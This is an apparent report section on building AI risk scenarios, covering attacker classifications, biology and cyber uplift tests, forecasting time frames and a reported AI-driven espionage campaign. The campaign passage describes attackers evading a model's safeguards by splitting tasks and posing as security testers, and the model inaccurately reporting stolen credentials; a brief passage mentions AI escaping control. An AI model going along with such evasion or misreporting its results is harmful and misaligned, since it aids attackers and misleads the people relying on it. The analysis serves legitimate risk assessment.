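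These scores should be read with some caution. SaferAI, which produced the review, favours detailed risk modelling and used a standard that one of its own researchers helped to develop. The review also scores written commitments, so a company with good internal risk models could score badly if it doesn't describe them. But regulators and the public can only judge what companies publish. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk is acceptable, which is the first step in Koessler and colleagues' method.

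## How the choice of actor and target changes the risk estimate

A company can approve or restrict a model based on test scores without naming an attacker or a victim. This is safe only if the estimated risk is about the same for every relevant attacker and victim. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it often differs. In a biology laboratory, AI models gave novices little measurable help, yet Anthropic judged that one of its later models could significantly help well-resourced groups. In hacking tests, a model took over an undefended company network, but the testers couldn't say what it would do to a well-defended one.

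### Two classifications of attackers

The scale SaferAI used for its nine cyber scenarios comes from a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in full. OC stands for "operational capacity".

| Level | Comparable to | Time and budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
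| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to 1,000 dollars | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to 10,000 dollars | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to 1 million dollars | Major infrastructure, no access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, and insiders |
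| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to 10 million dollars | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years, up to 1 billion dollars | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The scale ranks operations rather than people. A capable gang that sends the same malicious email to everyone is running an OC2 operation, but it may reach OC3 by spending six months on one bank.

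RAND acknowledges that it has combined money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into a single ranking. This loses the most detail at OC3, which includes both the resentful programmer at an electricity company and ransomware gangs with far more money and expertise, because RAND thinks that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping is useful for planning defences but less useful for estimating uplift, because the programmer already has a login and needs help moving through the network unseen, while the gang may know how to do that and need a way in. An analyst who writes only "OC3" hasn't specified which of these abilities the AI system would have to supply.

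AI also makes the OC levels harder to apply, because each level is defined by comparison with a number of people. An amateur whose AI system works as well as ten professionals would literally count as OC3, even though the amateur's motives, savings and fear of arrest haven't changed. A scenario should therefore record the attacker's level without AI. Otherwise readers can't tell from the label how much of the capability comes from AI.

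Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) classifies attackers by expertise and adds the kind of help AI gives them. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is the security firm where Gekker and colleagues wrote their paper. The table paraphrases the rows for human attackers.

| Actor | Gains expertise | Gains scale | Makes tools for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Causes harm if given access | Learns that hacking is an option | Gets access to today's best capabilities |
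| Technical non-expert | Runs a whole attack | Learns that hacking is an option | Automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a crime group | Attacks hardened targets | Sends tailored phishing emails in bulk | Automated attack tool |
| Cybersecurity expert | Runs a long, stealthy campaign | Finds and ranks targets | Automated attack tool |
| Nation state | Invents new kinds of attack | Runs many more stealthy campaigns | Automated attack tool |

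The columns correspond roughly to different numbers in SaferAI's formula for yearly damage. Expertise mostly raises the probability that an attempt succeeds, and scale raises the number of attempts. A tool that one person makes and others use raises the number of attackers. A test that measures only the attacker's skill covers just the first column.

The matrix lists possibilities without giving their probabilities or defining the boundaries between levels of expertise. "Automated attack tool" appears in four rows, although a tool written by a self-taught programmer and one written by a spy agency would do very different amounts of damage.

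The last row covers an AI model acting by itself and lists self-improvement and autonomous replication. RAND's scale has no equivalent. Murray and colleagues note that a loss-of-control scenario has no baseline in the usual sense, since nobody can measure how often an AI system would escape its developer's control without AI. The estimate has to start instead from how often the model attempts something harmful when it has the chance. AI agents under test committed breaches in 2026, so this row is not just theoretical.

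### Why one choice depends on the other

Both classifications say a great deal about the attacker and very little about the victim. Analysts might be tempted to fill the gap by choosing a target separately, but attackers don't pick victims at random. Amateurs mostly go where defences are weak, because a guarded target costs more effort, offers a smaller chance of success and brings a greater risk of arrest. In terms of probability, the analyst needs the chance of a target given the actor:

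$$P(\text{actor and target}) = P(\text{actor}) \times P(\text{target} \mid \text{actor})$$

Suppose that amateurs carry out 900 of every 1,000 attacks, that professionals carry out the other 100, and that 50 of the 1,000 are against electricity companies. If both groups chose victims in the same way, amateurs would account for 45 of those 50 attacks. Suppose that in reality they account for only two. If an amateur succeeds against an electricity company once in 1,000 attempts and a professional once in ten, the careless calculation predicts about half a successful attack and the correct one nearly five. An AI system that doubled the professionals' success rate would then add almost five more, and the careless analyst would expect an increase of only half an attack. (The numbers are invented.)

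RAND's ratings of attackers also depend on the victim it assumed. Its experts scored how feasible 38 ways of stealing an AI model would be for attackers at each OC level, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only widely available security. They judged eight of the methods feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers. Some of the scores for weaker attackers would presumably have been lower if the company had been better protected.

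RAND's companion scale of five security levels rates the target's defenses. A system at security level 1 can probably stop an OC1 operation, a system at level 2 can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on. At level 5, RAND claims only that stopping most OC5 operations is plausible. An analyst can therefore write "OC3 against level 2" to give readers a fair idea of how far the attacker's capability exceeds the target's defenses.

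The same AI capability, used by the same attacker, adds very different amounts of risk depending on the target. It probably matters most where the attacker is slightly too weak for the target. A ransomware gang that already gets into nine out of ten dental clinics can't improve much. If AI raised the gang's chance against a weapons contractor from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, it would still almost always fail. Against a moderately guarded bank, however, a rise from 10 to 30 per cent would triple the number of successful attacks.

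Weak attackers usually leave strong targets alone, but there are exceptions. An untargeted attack can hit a well-known company by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. These methods rely on the defender's mistakes, which companies with large security budgets also make.

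AI could also make an actor-target pairing realistic even if it has no history. SaferAI excluded attacks by amateurs on guarded defence companies because such attacks are rare, but they are rare partly because amateurs lack the skill, which a capable model might provide. Analysts can avoid missing such a change by keeping a list of the pairings they removed as rare and reviewing it whenever models improve sharply.

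### Novices and well-resourced groups

The best evidence on how AI affects beginners' performance comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, four-fifths of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant laboratory methods. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading AI models of the day, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

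For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, though other results showed weaker signs of one. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per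 cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A likely reason for the small effect is that novices can't tell when the model is wrong. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may lack the knowledge to notice or to ask a better question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody. Participants who used AI more weren't significantly more successful on the one task where the researchers could check this.

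The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Righetti, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier set his threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points in laboratory success among STEM graduates. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of his threshold for people like the trial's participants. But his formula multiplies its inputs, so the ratio of the success rates also matters. The interval for that ratio extends up to 2.62, and a group that succeeded 2.62 times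 as often would add 2.62 times as many deaths to his total.

Other features of the trial make it a limited guide to what an attacker could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain equipment and connect the steps. Participants also had only a four-hour introduction to using AI and couldn't study outside the sessions, which a determined attacker could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

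In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

These findings are compatible because they concern different people using different models. A well-resourced group can hire trained scientists, who already have the practical skills that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked and can recognise a bad answer. A model that is right most of the time could save such a group months of work. Mythos 5 is also about a year newer than most of the models in the trial, so it may be better at the tasks where those models gave wrong answers.

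The kind of evidence also differs, since Hong and colleagues counted how many people finished, whereas Anthropic judged what a type of attacker could do. Anthropic wrote "significantly" without specifying whether the group would work twice as fast or succeed ten times as often. Because both the user and the model changed, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from each. A trial that gave novices and trained scientists the same model would separate the two effects.

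The choice of actor can affect a release decision. A regulator who considered only novices could read the trial as a reason to allow a model without extra safeguards, but Anthropic's own statement would be a reason to require them if the regulator also considered well-funded groups. Leaving out skilled actors would also remove most of the baseline in Righetti's estimate.

### Undefended and defended networks

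The clearest evidence on targets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

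Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. The rise from three to six could be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. But the newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation that includes industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

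The simulated company was an easy target because it had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The attack also began after the intruder had entered the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The target class is therefore closer to the dental clinic than to the regional electricity company. Even Cooling Tower, which sounds closer to a power station, provides little evidence about an operator whose staff monitor its network.

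The May result also can't show whether a model crosses the threshold in Gekker and colleagues' infrastructure example. That threshold requires code that very probably escapes detection, and The Last Ones had no active detection.

AISI has since tested a harder target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. Its builders didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The network has a separate section for research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, dedicated computers for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity.

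Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. In December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to complete. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test.

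| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Closer to the inside than AISI intended, with no login |
| Planted weaknesses | Yes | No |
| Automatic defences | None | Protection on each machine, among others |
| People responding to alarms | None | None |
| Best result | 6 of 10 runs (Mythos Preview, May) | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra, December) |

This is much stronger evidence about defended targets, but the defences still had gaps. Nobody was watching for an intruder. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The software also lacked recent security updates, and an error in the network's set-up let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The simulated company had no cloud services or real employees, which most real organisations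 depend on.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. So the target class has widened from small, weakly defended companies to include reasonably protected ones where nobody responds to alarms. This class may well include hospitals, schools and medium-sized firms that can't afford a round-the-clock security team.

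The cost of these runs also complicates the choice of actor. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, which is within the several days and 1,000 dollars that RAND allows an amateur attacker (OC1). An amateur couldn't repeat the experiment with the public version, because AISI switched off safeguards that block such requests there, and would also need a way into the network. But if someone overcame both obstacles, lack of money would no longer keep OC1 attackers from this kind of target, and a scenario set that had dropped the pairing as unrealistic would need revising.

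Future tests may cover more of the range. AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with separate starting points inside and outside the network, which would show whether a model can get in as well as move around. Irregular is testing models on real systems instead of simulated ones. In its FrontierCyber test, described in Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), models attack phones, databases and live networks that keep their normal defences. Before each run, Irregular estimates the target's difficulty from facts such as how strong its defences are and how many people have already searched it for flaws. A decision maker could use results sorted in this way to see which target classes a model threatens, which a single overall score can't show.

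### A real campaign as a scenario record

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It was the first publicly reported case of an AI system carrying out most of a large cyberattack itself. Written as a scenario, it looks like this:

| Element | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Threat model | AI helps skilled attackers to run more attacks with fewer people |
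| Actor | A group that Anthropic judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state |
| Target class | About 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| Vector | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, connected to common hacking tools |
| Critical capability | Carrying out long sequences of hacking tasks with little supervision |
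| Time frame | Detected in mid-September 2025, followed by an investigation of about ten days |
| Outcome | Successful break-ins in a small number of cases, with no published estimate of the damage |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes said it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

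The record is more complete than most invented scenarios, but an analyst couldn't calculate the risk from it. Anthropic didn't name the victims or describe their defences. If "a small number" means three, the attackers succeeded about once in ten attempts, but outsiders don't know whether those three were the most poorly defended of the 30. There is also no baseline, because Anthropic couldn't observe how many of the same organisations the group would have broken into without AI. Most of the account comes only from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see its model's power and its own ability to catch misuse.

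Earlier threat models included some of this. Irregular's 2024 matrix has an entry for nation states using AI to run much stealthier campaigns, which closely matches what Anthropic reported a year later. Company thresholds also cover attacks automated from start to finish, and GTG-1002 came close to that.

The companies' assumptions about actors fit the case less well. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that most company thresholds focus on attackers with little skill and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded ones. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first, although it accepts that they could do great harm.

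That reasoning makes sense if AI mainly supplies knowledge, but GTG-1002 mainly needed labour. Its members apparently already knew how to attack a company, and Claude let a few of them attack about 30 organisations at once. A test that compares a model's advice with what an expert already knows would have shown little uplift for this group, because the gain was in the number of attacks it could attempt. SaferAI's cyber study missed a similar gain in its espionage scenario, where the AI estimators predicted that 2025 models would slow the attackers down. Claude's false reports partly support that prediction, but they didn't stop the campaign.

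Most written scenarios pair one actor with one kind of victim, but this group pursued companies and government agencies in several sectors at once. An analyst who modelled only the banks would have counted a fraction of the attempts. For an actor that AI helps mainly with scale, the target class should probably be everyone the group has a reason to spy on, grouped by how well they defend themselves.

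One detected campaign also can't show how common such campaigns are. RAND points out that most operations by skilled, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, so a count of known cases will be too low. Anthropic saw GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service. A group that ran a downloadable model on its own computers would have left no record with Anthropic.

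## Which time frame a scenario should cover

A spying operation that nobody discovers for years doesn't fit easily into a scenario that covers twelve months. The analyst could date it to the year of the break-in, the year the spies copied the files, or the year the victim found out. Part of the difficulty is that "time frame" can mean three different periods:

- the window, over which the analyst counts harm
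- the actor's time, which the attacker needs to prepare and carry out the attack
- the shelf life of the assumptions, during which the facts behind the estimate stay roughly true

A ransomware gang might need two weeks for an attack, a regulator might count a year's worth of harm, and a new AI model might make the estimate obsolete after four months. Gekker and colleagues use one year in their infrastructure example for both the window and the security software they assume, but don't discuss how long the insider needs.

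### Counting harm over a window

The five-year figure for electricity companies came from a general formula. For a constant yearly chance $p$ and independent years, the chance of at least one success in $n$ years is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a scenario has a constant 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs at least once is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9 per cent, over five years and about 26 per cent over thirty.

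But the yearly chance may not be constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, it reaches 16 per cent in the fifth year, and the five-year total is 28 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent. The years may not be independent either. For example, an analyst may estimate a yearly chance of 1 per cent because there is a 1 per cent chance that a capable group exists and, if it does, it would succeed every year. The five-year chance is then still 1 per cent, because a first year without an attack would show that there was no such group.

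Forecasts of the same catastrophe over several time frames show how much the end date matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The experts gave forecasts for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The first two columns of figures are the median expert's forecasts.

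| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Rapid progress adds less than one percentage point to the risk by 2030 but eight points by 2100. The relative increase, though, is largest in the shortest time frame. Somebody could therefore play down the danger by 2030 by quoting the added points, or stress it by quoting the relative increase.

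A yearly rate still depends on the window it is averaged over. In the rapid future, the forecasts imply about 0.2 points a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1 points a year after that. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another, but a single rate for the whole century would hide the more dangerous period.

The same survey also covered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by the end of 2050. If it does happen, the experts thought there was an even chance of it happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Multiplying these chances by the 62 per cent gives roughly 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031. A limit on risk therefore has to change with the time frame the scenario covers.

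Koessler and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, a shorter time frame needs a stricter risk threshold because it contains less of the total risk. For example, a limit of 5 per cent over five years corresponds to about 1 per cent in a single year if the yearly chance is constant. They also note that aviation sets limits per flight hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. For AI, they suggest that twelve months may suit companies' yearly business cycle.

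A scenario with a long time frame can be more comprehensive, but one with a short time frame is usually easier to assess. An analyst looking one year ahead can mostly assume that criminals, laws and security software will stay as they are today, but over ten years all of these could change.

### Harm that takes longer than the window

A stricter risk limit doesn't account for harm that occurs after the scenario's time frame ends. Koessler and colleagues cite biological weapons, which may take several years to develop and would fall outside a twelve-month scope. If a group starts work on the day a model is released and needs three years to build a weapon, a one-year scenario includes none of the resulting deaths, however strict the limit is.

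The choice of time window can also exclude actors unintentionally. A one-year window covers all of a hobbyist's attack but only part of a state operation that takes years. A decision maker who fixes the window first, as in the infrastructure example, should check which attackers could finish in time.

A short window can exaggerate the effect of AI too. Imagine a group that needs three years to build a weapon and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. An AI system cuts the work to nine months but leaves the chance of success unchanged. The risk from this group rises from zero to 20 per cent in a one-year scenario and doesn't rise in a five-year scenario. The one-year increase includes harm that might have happened later without AI, but the five-year figure doesn't show that the police have lost more than two years in which to find the group.

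One remedy is to count the attacks that begin during the window and follow each to its end. Righetti does something similar, counting the people who would try to cause an epidemic in a given year but allowing three years for the deaths to accumulate. But the analyst then has to predict how well doctors and police will respond in three years' time, the kind of guess a short window was supposed to avoid.

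### How quickly the assumptions expire

Cybersecurity has the best measurements of how fast a scenario's assumptions go out of date. AISI estimates how long a human expert would take to do the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

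Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, conducted with ten security experts. AISI also calculated a rate for general software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If task length doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year.

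| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

At AISI's February rate, the length of task that AI can do grows roughly sixfold over a one-year scenario. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, and six times that is about an hour and a half. Over five years, the same rate would multiply task length by about 7,000, which is mostly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

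Risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the length of tasks AI can complete. A sixfold increase in that length may make no difference to a dental clinic already vulnerable to ordinary ransomware, but it may matter a great deal to a company whose network takes an expert a full day to cross. AISI says its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

The doubling times are also less exact than they look. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Leaving out any one model keeps the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the trend. But AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit recent models succeeded too often for it to calculate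 a time horizon. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

The Zero Energy test, the hardened network that two OpenAI models broke into, is more recent evidence of how fast cyber capabilities are improving. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the test took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI said in December that it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down. The time and money needed for an attack also fell quickly. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and 429 dollars to solve the test, more than two and a half times the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. An analyst who relied on the first model's figures would have greatly overestimated both once the second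 was available.

Assumptions about who can use a model also go out of date. A developer's safeguards don't stop an attacker who has downloaded a similar model from somebody else. AISI found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a scenario that relies on the developer's safeguards may be out of date within about half a year. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

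Governments can change access even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, shortly after its survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A scenario written the day before, in which a criminal abroad uses either model, would have needed revising at once.

The extra risk from a particular model depends on what else attackers could use, which makes progress elsewhere relevant to decisions about that model. A year later, attackers may have something better, so the older model adds little risk even while the total risk from AI is higher. The model's own abilities may also improve after release. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the first, and AISI found that recent models gain the most from being allowed more tokens.

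SaferAI's risk models don't include these changes. Murray and colleagues concede that their models are static, so an estimate of yearly damage describes one set of attackers, defences and AI abilities, even though all three may change during the year. They can redo the estimate when a better AI model arrives, but the new estimate will also be static.

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have drawn a similar conclusion about companies' planning. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their warning in June that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years".

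### Replacing the date with a capability

An analyst can write "once AI can do this" instead of "by 2028", and then estimate the harm that would follow from the ability without having to predict when it will arrive. Righetti's estimate, for example, applies whenever an AI system crosses his thresholds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that combined the two approaches. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change under thirteen conditions about what AI could do by early 2026. One condition was that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which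 is about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent for the year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. The generalists gave similar answers. If AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they assumed two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would not offer their most capable models for download and would protect them against attempts to trick them into helping, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

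Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. A government that had planned around the experts' date would have been at least five years late. The conditional estimate was still usable because it didn't depend on that date.

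The estimate is harder to interpret. Participants who expected the ability after 2030 had to imagine it arriving by early 2026. AI would then be improving much faster than they thought, so the models of 2028 would be better at many other things as well. Some of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent probably reflects this faster progress rather than the danger from skill at the virology test.

A later survey, which accompanied the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, also casts doubt on whether people react as strongly to a real advance as to an imagined one. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the virology team. Their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, although the question now also counted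 outbreaks that killed fewer people but cost at least 1 trillion dollars. The two panels differed, and some people may not have heard about o3. But a regulator who had switched from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent when o3 passed the test would have put the risk at five times the second panel's median.

The second panel made the opposite mistake, overestimating how well novices with AI would do at practical work. Before seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster predicted that 27 per cent of them would complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5 per cent did. The virologists overestimated by more than the superforecasters, with a median of 40 per cent against 16, though the groups were small. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, and their median estimate for the 2028 outbreak fell slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

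AI reached expert level on a written virology test years earlier than expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than expected. Either ability could serve as the condition in a scenario about a novice making a virus. The written test would have triggered safeguards in April 2025, when the laboratory condition had not been met. The laboratory condition suits that scenario better because it is closer to what the attacker has to do. But a written test is much cheaper to repeat with each new model, and it may be a reasonable condition for scenarios about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills.

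Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 and 25 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 rose to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold difference in success rates therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because success in the laboratory is only one step towards an epidemic. Most forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction of the success rate with AI was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

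Time still matters in a scenario with a well-chosen capability condition. The Institute still had to specify that it was counting epidemics in 2028. The number of people who want to cause an epidemic and the quality of DNA screening can also change between the day an expert answers and the day AI meets the condition. Somebody also has to keep running the test, or nobody will know that AI has met the condition.

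### When to look again

The EU's rules use dates and capabilities together. Under Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled with other companies.

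Pooling forecasts should reduce the influence of one company's optimism, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. The Institute's biorisk study was a pooled forecast, and most of its participants were wrong by years about the virology test. A range of dates is more useful than a single one here, because it shows a company how early it might need its safeguards.

The Code also requires developers to reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. In cybersecurity, twelve months at AISI's February rate is about two and a half doublings, so a company that wanted to review its cyber scenarios after every doubling would have to do so about every five months.

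A fixed interval is still useful as a backstop, since a company that reviews its scenarios only when a model passes a test might go years without noticing that its attackers have changed. Some of the information for a review can come only from models already in use. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July, the European Commission's AI Office discussed how evidence of real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessments after release. For instance, a sudden increase in requests about power station control software would be a good reason to reopen an electricity scenario before its yearly review.

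## Whether more detail improves an estimate, and what a short list misses

A company that reopens its electricity scenario after a rise in suspicious requests will probably make it more detailed. It might specify that the attacker is a resentful programmer who works for the electricity company and reaches the control room from an office computer. The new version is easier to picture and to turn into a test. But it describes a less likely event, because each added condition rules out some of the ways a blackout could happen. For any events $A$ and $B$:

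$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

If there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody blacks out the region this year, the chance that a resentful programmer does it can't be higher than 2 per cent. But the detail in narrow scenarios may make people think they are more likely than they are, and a short list of such scenarios may leave out much of the risk.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often break this rule when they judge future events. In April 1982 they asked 245 students in British Columbia how likely various events were to happen in 1983. Half the students saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the same outcome with a possible cause. That July they repeated the experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios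 in their work.

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
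| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.36% |

The averages are geometric means. Each detailed version is a special case of the general one, so its estimate should have been no higher. But the professionals' estimate for a break in diplomatic relations was more than three times as high when the scenario included an invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion would have made a break in relations quite likely, and this seems to have raised the estimate even though the invasion itself was improbable.

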